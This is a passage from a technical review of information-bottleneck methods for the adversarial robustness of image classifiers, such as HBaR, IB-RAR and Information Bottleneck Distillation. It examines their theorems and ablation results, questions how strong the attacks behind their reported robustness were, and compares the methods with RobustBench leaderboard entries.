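Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add HSIC to ordinary training. Their method, HBaR (HSIC bottleneck as regularizer), minimises

cross-entropy + λx Σⱼ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λy Σⱼ HSIC(Y, Zⱼ),

where Zⱼ is the output of layer j and the sums run over all the layers. The first penalty discourages dependence on the image, and the second term rewards dependence on the label. The reward also discourages the network from shrinking its codes, since that would lower HSIC(Y,Z) too.

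An earlier method by Ma and colleagues used HSIC to train a network one layer at a time, without backpropagation. Wang and colleagues measured its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at only 59.2%. HBaR keeps backpropagation and adds only the computation needed to compare the images within each batch. HBaR's trained classifier is deterministic, so an attacker has no noise to average out.

The HSIC values that Wang and colleagues report don't match their formula. With the kernels they describe, the batch estimate can't exceed about 1, but they report values of up to 56. Their values for the labels reach at most 9.00, which would fit a normalised version of HSIC, whose maximum for ten classes is 9. Normalising would also make it harder to lower the penalty by shrinking the codes. The reported values are still useful for comparing networks within the paper.

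This loss favours the brittle feature over the sturdy one in the earlier two-feature example, where A is ±5 and matches the label 95% of the time, while B is ±0.01 and always matches it. Mutual information penalised the two one-bit codes equally, but HSIC is sensitive to scale and penalises the code from B less. Unless the kernel is extremely narrow, the similarity of two inputs depends almost entirely on A, and the code from B is related to A only through the label. Its HSIC with the input is therefore 19% lower than that of the code from A. Its HSIC with the label, which the loss rewards, is 23% higher.

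### The two theorems

Wang and colleagues support HBaR with two theorems about classifiers with two classes and a single output h(X). The first states that, for any layer Z,

HSIC(X,Z) ≥ c · Var(h(X)),

where c is a constant that depends on the kernels and on how large the functions in the network can get. A low HSIC thus forces the output to vary little from image to image. But a good classifier's output has to vary between classes. If it is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, its variance is 1, however robust or fragile it is. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for the label term, but the theorem itself doesn't distinguish useful variation from sensitivity to an attack.

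The second theorem is about perturbations. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates of equal variance σ², then for every perturbation δ within an L∞ budget r,

E|h(X+δ) − h(X)| ≤ C · (r d / σ) · HSIC(X,Z) + o(r),

where d is the number of input values, C collects the remaining factors, and o(r) is a remainder that becomes negligible for small r.

This guarantee is weak, partly because photographs aren't Gaussian and their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and hope to prove a more general version. The assumption of equal variances also excludes the example with A and B, where the danger comes from a feature on a much smaller scale. The bound is loose too. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, r times d is 96, so even if C and σ were 1, HSIC would have to be below about 0.02 for the theorem to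 rule out a change from −1 to +1.

The theorem also averages over images. An average change of 0.1 could mean that every output moves by 0.1, or that 5% of outputs flip from −1 to +1 and the rest don't change. The average is also for a single δ, whereas a real attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A perturbation that follows the gradient for one image usually has much less effect on another.

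The last step of the proof would cover a different δ for each image, but it relies on an earlier step that doesn't hold. For Gaussian inputs, the covariance between an input value and the output equals σ² times the output's average slope. The proof uses HSIC to limit this average slope, then replaces it with the average absolute slope, which can be much larger. For example, if h(x) = cos(50x) and x is a standard Gaussian, the positive and negative slopes average to zero, but the average absolute slope is about 32. Without the replacement, the argument limits only how far a shared perturbation moves the average output, where increases on some images can offset decreases on others.

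The proofs of both theorems also apply HSIC's limit on covariances to any continuous function with bounded values, but that limit holds only for functions that are smooth by the kernel's standard. Suppose the input is B alone and the code is its sign. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, HSIC is at most 0.00005, because the kernel's similarity between +0.01 and −0.01 is almost 1. Yet the output can be ±1, with a variance of 1, and a perturbation of 0.02 reverses it. The first theorem can hold here only if c is tiny, and then a low HSIC guarantees practically nothing.

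### HBaR without adversarial training

The experiments therefore have to carry the case for HBaR. Wang and colleagues also combined it with adversarial training, but its performance without adversarial examples is the better test of the penalty itself. They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the attack was PGD with 20 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and on MNIST it was PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. They also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed:

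| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 95.32% | 8.57% | 99.23% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy and input penalty | 10.03% | 10.10% | 11.38% | 10.00% |
| Cross-entropy and label reward | 95.50% | 1.90% | 99.33% | 0.00% |
| Both HSIC terms, no cross-entropy | 19.30% | 8.58% | 30.08% | 9.47% |
| Full HBaR loss | 95.35% | 34.85% | 98.90% | 8.33% |

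On CIFAR-10, the full loss raised accuracy under PGD from 8.57% to 34.85% without reducing clean accuracy. The HSIC input penalty alone made the network collapse to guessing, and the HSIC label reward alone lowered accuracy under attack.

On MNIST, the network trained with the full loss had only 8.33% accuracy under attack, lower than a classifier that gives every image the same label. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 89.6% accuracy under the same attack. MNIST is usually easier to defend than CIFAR-10, so a real gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 should probably have appeared on MNIST too.

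Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on the input penalty for CIFAR-10, keeping λy at 0.05. The HSIC values are for the last hidden layer.

| λx | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Y,Z) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 43.48 | 8.93 | 95.36% | 2.91% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 8.77 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 8.45 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
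| 0.007 | 4.81 | 8.24 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 8.21 | 95.13% | 8.43% |
| 0.010 | 4.09 | 7.87 | 92.33% | 2.90% |

Accuracy under attack peaks sharply at 0.006 and has dropped by three-quarters at 0.008, even though HSIC(X,Z) is lower there and clean accuracy and HSIC(Y,Z) have hardly changed. If lower dependence on the input made the network robust, accuracy under attack should keep rising until the network starts to lose label information. The network trained with cross-entropy alone has an HSIC(X,Z) of 3.45, lower than any in the table. On MNIST, a small input penalty without the label reward reduced HSIC(X,Z) from 45.29 to 3.22, but accuracy under PGD stayed at zero.

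A peak this narrow could reflect chance differences in how well PGD worked against each network. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) documents such differences for TRADES, a form of adversarial training. With identical settings on CIFAR-100, some random seeds produced networks that were far more accurate under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack.

### Was the attack too weak?

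The undefended CIFAR-10 network's 8.57% accuracy under attack is suspiciously high, because a working multi-step attack at 8/255 normally reduces such a network's accuracy to almost zero. In *IB-RAR*, Xu, Perin and Picek (2023) attacked an undefended ResNet-18 with the same budget and step size but only ten steps, and its accuracy fell to 0.00%.

The two networks differed in their training, which may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 300 passes through the data, while Xu and colleagues stopped at 60 and used weight decay, which keeps the weights small and tends to limit the logits. Longer training without such a limit may have made Wang and colleagues' network so confident that PGD missed errors, as probably happened with the undefended networks of Korshunova and colleagues.

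*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that every iterative attack using the cross-entropy loss suffered from gradient masking on a 20-layer residual network. Even with no limit on pixel changes, one of these attacks left the network with 16% accuracy, when it should have reduced accuracy to zero.

The 8.57% shows that some networks in the experiment kept accuracy they probably shouldn't have, and the best HBaR network may be one of them. It doesn't prove that the attack also failed against HBaR. PGD can work against this kind of training, since it left some of the HBaR networks in the table with less than 3% accuracy.

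The AutoAttack results in the paper strengthen this suspicion. Wang and colleagues tested HBaR, VIB and other bottleneck methods at budgets of 0.8/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and found HBaR the most robust in almost all cases. The vertical axis of their plot ends at 40%, so HBaR apparently kept no more than about 40% accuracy even at 0.8/255. Under twenty-step PGD, it kept nearly as much, 34.85%, at 8/255, which is ten times that budget. Since accuracy should fall considerably as the budget grows from 0.8/255 to 8/255, HBaR's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably far below the PGD figure.

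Wang and colleagues call the gain without adversarial training "modest" and warn that new attacks might defeat their method. The code repository *HBaR*, from Northeastern University's SPIRAL research group, includes trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so anyone can test the method against other attacks. Running the gradient-free Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 network would be a simple check for misleading gradients.

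### Selected layers and channels: IB-RAR

Xu and colleagues' method, IB-RAR, uses a loss of the same form as HBaR's. They write the loss in terms of mutual information but compute HSIC instead. They also make two changes, which they test mainly on VGG16, a network with five blocks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers.

The first change is to apply the HSIC terms to only some of the layers. To choose them, Xu and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each block or layer, with the HSIC terms applied only there, and attacked it with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0.05% or less for each of the first four blocks, 8.25% for the fifth, and 9.85% and 3.27% for the first two fully connected layers. Applying the terms to the fifth block and these two layers together raised accuracy to 35.86%, compared with 25.61% when they were applied to all layers.

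The second change removes channels, the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. Xu and colleagues estimate the HSIC between the label and each channel of the last convolutional layer, then set the 5% of channels with the lowest estimates to zero. They expect these channels to carry mostly noise that an attacker could use.

| Training | VGG16, FGSM | VGG16, PGD | ResNet-18, FGSM | ResNet-18, PGD |
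|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 11.80% | 0.10% | 5.22% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy and channel removal | 12.89% | 0.16% | 4.26% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy and label reward | 31.66% | 0.06% | 8.90% | 0.00% |
| Full loss, no channel removal | 43.49% | 12.39% | 40.46% | 3.85% |
| IB-RAR | 55.92% | 35.86% | 39.34% | 5.37% |

Here the undefended networks' accuracy falls to nearly zero, so the attack works on at least some networks. FGSM again overstated robustness, since VGG16 trained with only the label reward kept 31.66% accuracy under FGSM but 0.06% under PGD.

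The gain depends heavily on the network architecture. IB-RAR's 35.86% on VGG16 falls to 5.37% on ResNet-18. Without channel removal, IB-RAR's loss has the same form as HBaR's, and ResNet-18 kept 3.85%, a ninth of what Wang and colleagues reported for HBaR on ResNet-18. The loss weights and training length differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that HBaR's result is hard to reproduce under other settings.

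Surprisingly, removing 5% of the channels almost triples VGG16's accuracy under attack but does not improve that of a network trained with cross-entropy alone. Xu and colleagues explain that only the HSIC terms separate informative channels from uninformative ones. They plot the features of clean images and find the classes further apart with IB-RAR, though this separation may not hold for perturbed images. Because they chose the layers by accuracy under PGD, the selection would favour a layer that makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find just as much as one that makes the network more robust.

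### The adaptive attack on IB-RAR

Xu and colleagues also designed an adaptive version of PGD specifically to attack their defence. It raises the whole training loss rather than only the cross-entropy, so it is also meant to increase the dependence between codes and images and reduce the dependence between codes and labels.

| Attack on IB-RAR (VGG16) | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 35.86% | 31.37% |
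| Adaptive PGD | 15.38% | 22.64% |

They concluded that IB-RAR is robust to this attack because it still beats the undefended network, but the results suggest that ordinary PGD overestimated its robustness. The classifier doesn't use the HSIC terms to make its prediction, so including them in the attack can only help find errors, not create them. The ten-step adaptive attack fooled the network on at least 20 of every 100 test images that ordinary ten-step PGD had failed on. On those images, the HSIC terms may have supplied a gradient where the cross-entropy, which ordinary PGD follows, was flat.

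The adaptive attack isn't reliable either. It was less successful with 100 steps than with ten, although a longer attack should do at least as well if it keeps the best perturbation it finds. The HSIC terms probably came to dominate the loss, so the attack kept raising them at the expense of misclassification. A margin loss would be a more natural choice than the training loss. If an image counted as robust only when it survived all four attacks, robust accuracy would be at most 15.38%, and perhaps considerably less. Xu and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, but they agree that bottleneck methods trained without adversarial examples can't match adversarial training.

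### Privacy penalties under AutoAttack

Torp and colleagues report AutoAttack results for both kinds of penalty, though in networks trained for privacy. MID uses a variational bottleneck to limit mutual information. BiDO, by Peng and colleagues (2022), applies the same loss as HBaR to the outputs of a residual network's four main blocks. Torp and colleagues trained networks with these defences to recognise celebrities in two photograph collections, FaceScrub (530 people) and CelebA (1,000 people), and attacked 1,024 images per network.

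At the usual budget of about 8/255 (ε = 0.031), every network, defended or not, fell to 0% accuracy, except MID on CelebA, which kept 0.3% to 0.4%. These results are too close to rank the methods, so Torp and colleagues repeated the attack with much smaller budgets. Each cell below lists the undefended network first, then MID, then BiDO.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 |
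|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 95.8%, 95.0%, 92.8% | 89.9%, 77.0%, 84.7% | 12.2%, 0.6%, 12.1% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 95.0%, 92.4%, 88.4% | 89.6%, 82.5%, 78.4% | 19.4%, 9.3%, 7.5% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 83.8%, 80.2%, 74.7% | 67.5%, 54.2%, 59.0% | 5.0%, 13.9%, 6.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 85.9%, 73.7%, 62.5% | 74.6%, 45.2%, 39.4% | 8.4%, 16.8%, 0.7% |

A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level in an image file, so saving the image would mostly round the perturbation away. At this budget, both penalties made the networks less accurate than no defence in all four cases, though much of BiDO's deficit was already present on clean images. The results at 0.0025 are mixed. On CelebA, MID improved accuracy over no defence with both networks, and BiDO improved it slightly with one.

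MID's scores need particular caution because its latent code seems to have been noisy during the attack. On CelebA with ResNet-152, MID kept 72% to 73% accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks at a budget of 0.00001, which should change almost nothing. Yet only 57.4% of images were classified correctly under all four. BiDO, which has no noise, scored 75% both on each attack and on all four combined. Each attack on MID draws fresh noise, so an image has several chances to be misclassified at random.

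Noise can also make MID look too robust. At ε = 0.031 on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, Square Attack left MID with 88.8% accuracy, but Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced it to 0.9%. Torp and colleagues used the standard AutoAttack rather than the version that averages gradients over the noise, so MID's lead on CelebA at ε = 0.0025 may come from noisy gradients. Using the cross-entropy attack alone avoids giving MID repeated chances to fail. Under that attack, at ε = 0.0005 with ResNet-152, MID is still less accurate than the undefended network on FaceScrub (79.3% against 90.0%) but slightly more accurate on CelebA (70.4% against 67.7%).

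The BiDO results are easier to interpret as measurements of robustness, but they are weak evidence about compression, because BiDO's standard settings didn't lower HSIC(X,Z). On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, HSIC(X,Z) was between 73.6 and 73.7 in all four blocks, compared with 71.7 to 72.7 without a defence. On ResNet-18 it rose much more, from 37.8 to 73.8 in the third block. These settings give the label reward ten times the weight of the input penalty. A code that identifies one of 530 people has to depend on the photograph, so the reward may have outweighed the penalty.

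Torp and colleagues then removed the label reward and reduced λx from 0.05 to 0.001. This lowered HSIC(X,Z) in the first three blocks of ResNet-152 to 2.2, 1.3 and 9.3, but it stayed at 71.8 in the last block. The network's clean accuracy was 94.0%. They tested it against privacy attacks but report no AutoAttack results for it, so their experiments don't measure how actually lowering HSIC affects adversarial robustness.

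## Adding a bottleneck to adversarial training

HBaR's 34.85% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training looked too good, and a later test supports that suspicion. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with HBaR and with CEB. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0% for both methods. A bottleneck might still help a network that also trains on adversarial examples, but the reported gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack are mostly about one percentage point or less.

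### The combined loss

Wang and colleagues replace the ordinary cross-entropy in the HBaR loss with the worst-case loss from adversarial training. The network then minimises

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λx Σⱼ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λy Σⱼ HSIC(Y, Zⱼ).

The first term uses perturbed images, while the HSIC terms use the clean originals. The penalty therefore limits how strongly the codes depend on clean images, but not how far an attack can move the codes.

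IB-RAR, the method of Xu and colleagues, has a combined loss of the same form. They also tried computing the penalty on the perturbed images. Accuracy under PGD, the attack they trained against, rose or stayed about the same, but accuracy under other attacks fell.

Both groups also added their penalties to two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises the difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and for its perturbed copy. MART includes a similar penalty and gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation.

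The bottleneck has a small weight in the combined loss. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set λx to 0.006 when they used HBaR alone, but to 0.0005 with PGD training and 0.0001 with TRADES or MART.

### HBaR's gains under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network five times. The table gives the mean accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and the standard deviation across those runs.

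| Network | Adversarial training | Without HBaR | With HBaR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.42% ± 0.06 | 44.46% ± 0.17 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.38% ± 0.07 | 49.43% ± 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 47.97% ± 0.16 | 48.21% ± 0.10 | 0.24 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 47.25% ± 0.12 | 47.60% ± 0.13 | 0.35 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 52.71% ± 0.17 | 53.53% ± 0.13 | 0.82 |
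| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 45.48% ± 0.10 | 46.99% ± 0.14 | 1.51 |

The gain of 0.05 points is smaller than the spread between runs, so HBaR had no measurable effect on the best ResNet-18. The gain of 0.82 points on the wider network is about five times the spread and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The spread between runs may be wider in other experiments. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs of a low-compute form of adversarial training on ResNet-18. With that much variation, HBaR's gain of 0.24 points with MART is hard to tell from chance. The low-compute method also reached 50.45% under AutoAttack without a bottleneck, a point more than HBaR with TRADES.

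The largest gain on ResNet-18 is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues attacked the same networks using PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and accuracy was 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it. Both figures are lower than the AutoAttack scores, so AutoAttack missed some errors. Under the stronger attack, the gain over PGD training is 0.63 points instead of 1.04.

To find out which part of the penalty mattered, Wang and colleagues removed one HSIC term at a time from HBaR with TRADES on the wider network:

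| λx (input penalty) | λy (label reward) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.66% | 52.71% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 80.19% | 45.33% |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 84.74% | 51.50% |
| 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 85.37% | 53.40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 85.61% | 53.53% |

The input penalty (the compression term) lowered robust accuracy by 7 points when used alone. The label reward alone also lowered it, but using both improved on TRADES. Halving the input penalty made almost no difference.

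MNIST gives compression more support. There the input penalty alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 86.62% to 90.95%, and adding the label reward brought it to 91.57%. (The caption names TRADES as the training method, but the figures match those for PGD training.)

### Robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues tested the final version of each network, which can make a penalty look more useful than it is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first learning rate reduction in adversarial training, then falls significantly as training continues. A penalty that slows this fall improves the final score, but so does keeping an earlier copy of the network, which takes almost no extra effort.

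Kuang and colleagues trained the competing methods themselves on a ResNet-18 and tested both the best and the last checkpoint of each network. They picked the best checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD on the test set, which slightly inflates the results for every method. They combined CEB and HBaR with adversarial training but don't say which variant they used.

| Training | AutoAttack, best copy | AutoAttack, last copy |
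|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.73% | 41.58% |
| TRADES | 49.58% | 47.02% |
| CEB | 48.87% | 45.85% |
| HBaR | 49.77% | 48.64% |

HBaR leads TRADES by 1.62 points at the last checkpoints but by only 0.19 at the best ones. Most of HBaR's benefit in this comparison is therefore protection against overfitting. CEB beat PGD training but not TRADES.

Takahashi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, and TRADES and HBaR both scored 49.75% under AutoAttack. HBaR had higher clean accuracy, 85.07% to 83.51%. Wang and colleagues had also found that adding HBaR to PGD training improved clean accuracy, by almost 4 points in one case on CIFAR-100. When they added it to TRADES and MART, clean accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly.

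### IB-RAR's gains and a failed attack

Xu and colleagues report larger gains for IB-RAR but no AutoAttack results. They attacked adversarially trained VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, FAB and NIFGSM (a multi-step relative of FGSM). IB-RAR raised accuracy by an average of 3.07 points across these attacks and three kinds of adversarial training.

The gain depends on the attack. Under PGD, accuracy rose by 2.64 points with PGD training and 0.21 with TRADES, but fell by 0.30 with MART. Under Carlini–Wagner, the strongest of the five attacks on these networks, the gains were between 3.5 and 4 points. The PGD-trained network still benefited under a longer attack of 100 PGD steps, with 42.01% accuracy without IB-RAR and 44.60% with it. These results are more credible than those for IB-RAR without adversarial training, where an adaptive attack had more than halved the reported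 robustness.

The ResNet-18 results show a clear sign that the Carlini–Wagner attack failed. It reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%, while FAB reduced it to 42.26%. Carlini–Wagner therefore failed to find adversarial examples for at least 31 of every 100 test images where they exist. One possible cause is that the constant c was too small, which gives more weight to keeping the perturbation small than to causing a misclassification.

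Accuracy under an attack that barely changes the inputs is effectively clean accuracy. With MART, IB-RAR raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 3.89 points and its accuracy under Carlini–Wagner by 3.78. Xu and colleagues count the Carlini–Wagner gain as robustness and include it in their overall average of 2.66 points. With PGD training and TRADES, IB-RAR improved ResNet-18 by less than half a point under every attack.

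Weak baselines may explain some of the larger gains. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10, IB-RAR raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 9.74% to 16.60%. Wang and colleagues had reached 26.05% with PGD training alone, using the same architecture and number of attack steps. Xu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, twenty times the value Kuang and colleagues used, which may have lowered their networks' accuracy. If so, IB-RAR may have partly compensated for poor training settings, and the same penalty might improve a well-trained network less.

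### Information Bottleneck Distillation

In distillation, a network called the student learns to imitate another network, the teacher. Kuang and colleagues base their method, Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), on a teacher that has already gone through adversarial training. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the teacher is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES and the student is a ResNet-18, about a quarter of its size. Each training step works as follows:

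1. An attack perturbs each clean image x within the budget to produce x′, a copy for which the student's prediction differs as much as possible from its prediction for x.
2. The teacher classifies the clean image. Its output is a soft label, such as 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% for the other classes.
3. The student classifies both x and x′, and the loss compares each prediction with the teacher's soft label.
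4. Both networks process x′, and the loss penalises differences between their intermediate features.

Written out, the loss is

(1 − α) CE(h(x), t) + α CE(h(x′), t) + β Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖Tᵢ(x′) − Sⱼ(x′)‖²,

where CE is the cross-entropy, h is the student's prediction and t is the soft label. Tᵢ and Sⱼ are features from layer i of the teacher and layer j of the student, after resizing and averaging over channels. Kuang and colleagues set α to 0.9 and β to 0.8.

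The weights aᵢⱼ come from an attention module, a small trainable component that compares summaries of the two networks' layers. They determine how strongly each student layer should match each teacher layer, which is useful when the two networks have different designs.

Kuang and colleagues derive this loss from the bottleneck objective. The cross-entropy terms stand in for I(Z;Y), as in VIB, but use the teacher's soft labels instead of the true ones. The feature term stands in for compression. It is half the squared distance from an image's code to the teacher's features T for that image, whereas the simplest form of CEB uses the distance to the class mean.

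### Does matching features compress anything?

The feature term limits I(Z;X|T), the information that the student's code carries about the image beyond what the teacher's features already contain. Since both networks compute their features from the image,

I(Z;X|T) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;T).

In CEB, the label takes the place of T, so a code without residual information carries at most 3.3 bits for ten classes. The teacher's features can carry far more, and the IBD loss doesn't compress them, so a student that copied them exactly would have no feature penalty, however much information about the image they contained.

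Matching the teacher's features can even encourage the student to keep detail. Suppose the code is a single number, and the teacher's feature is 1.5 for one cat and 2.5 for another. With a class mean of 2, the CEB penalty is zero if the student gives both cats the code 2, and ½ · 0.5² = 0.125 nats per cat if it gives them the codes 1.5 and 2.5. The IBD penalty is 0.125 nats per cat for the shared code and zero for the separate ones.

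The loss also contains no noise. The derivation treats features as the centres of noisy codes, but the student classifies from the features directly, so nothing limits how finely they can distinguish images. The feature term is better understood as training the student to imitate how a robust network responds to attacked images, which may still improve robustness.

### Where the robustness comes from

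Kuang and colleagues tested what each part of IBD contributes:

| Version of IBD | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.17% | 52.11% |
| Without feature matching | 83.37% | 51.48% |
| True labels instead of soft labels | 85.25% | 48.35% |
| Soft labels from a non-robust teacher | 86.38% | 43.79% |

The robust teacher's soft labels matter most. Replacing them with the true labels lowers the score by 3.76 points, while removing the feature term lowers it by only 0.63. Without that term, IBD performs about as well as RSLAD, an earlier distillation method that uses robust soft labels and scored 51.52%.

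Even the 0.63-point effect of feature matching is uncertain. Kuang and colleagues report two AutoAttack scores for a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-18 teacher, 51.46% in one table and 50.52% in another. Unless the teachers differed, results for the same setup varied by 0.94 points, more than the effect itself.

The WideResNet teacher scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, about a percentage point more than its ResNet-18 student. A student of the same size as the teacher reached 55.65%, so distillation can produce a student more robust than its teacher. Kuang and colleagues suggest that this is because soft labels reduce overfitting and this teacher was not very strong. With a much stronger teacher, which scored 64.25%, the ResNet-18 student reached only 51.96% and the larger student 57.12%.

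IBD also made a student somewhat robust without training it on adversarial examples. The student kept 25.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, while HBaR and CEB kept none. But the student's teacher had trained on adversarial examples, so the result doesn't show that a bottleneck can replace adversarial training.

### Two teachers

Robust teachers make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks do. In July 2026, Takahashi and colleagues therefore added a second teacher trained only on clean images. In their "double distillation", the clean teacher supplies soft labels for clean images and the robust teacher supplies them for attacked ones. In "joint distillation", the student also matches the features of both teachers.

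| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack without the attention module |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, retrained | 83.25% | 51.81% | 51.93% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 51.22% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 51.36% |

Joint distillation improved clean accuracy by 0.77 points and robust accuracy by 0.08. Takahashi and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, but 0.08 points is well within the spreads found in similar experiments.

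Removing the attention module from the original IBD slightly raised its robust accuracy, from 51.81% to 51.93%. This difference is too small to show that attention does harm, but it is no evidence that IBD needs it. Takahashi and colleagues found that the attention weights became equal after about a dozen passes through the data, so the module stopped selecting layers. They attribute this to weight decay. The two-teacher methods, however, lost up to half a percentage point without the module, possibly because it still helped early in training.

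Tuning the original method, IBD, removes most of joint distillation's advantage. With no weight decay on the attention module, 20 attack steps in training instead of 10, and α = 0.85, IBD reached 83.65% clean accuracy and 52.07% under AutoAttack. Takahashi and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of these two accuracies. The tuned IBD scores 64.19, compared with 64.16 for joint distillation's best result. Joint distillation's clean accuracy is 0.37 points higher, but it takes about 1.5 times as long to train.

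### The current state of adversarial training

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger reported attack. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with extra synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this network first in June.

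*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead names MeanSparse as the most robust network, with a score of 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. MeanSparse modifies the same network after training by suppressing small variations in its features. Its score falls to 73.10% under an attack that replaces this added step with a smoother function when computing gradients.

The best ResNet-18 with a bottleneck, Kuang and colleagues' IBD student at 52.11%, is more than 21 points behind the leader and slightly below Bunzel's average of 53.44% for the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. Much of the gap to the leader comes from network size and extra training images. A fairer comparison is with the best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard trained without extra images, which has 52.48% robust accuracy, close to the IBD student's, and a higher clean accuracy of 85.71%. A network of nearly the same design trained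 with synthetic images reaches 58.50% robust accuracy.

Larger networks show a similar pattern. Kuang and colleagues' best WideResNet-34-10, trained with IBD and a technique that also perturbs the network's weights, scored 57.18%. The best leaderboard entry of that design trained without extra images scored 58.04%. HBaR with TRADES reached 53.53% on a WideResNet-28-10, while the best network of that design, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reached 67.73%.

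RobustBench also lists 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, a figure missing from the 2021 re-evaluation of CEB. The best CEB classifier keeps 15.8% under a comparable attack.

Adding a bottleneck hasn't eliminated the loss of accuracy on clean images. Bunzel estimates that the defended CIFAR-10 networks average 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. His figure for an ordinary ResNet-18 is 93.02%, about 10 points above the IBD student and 9 above the student with two teachers.
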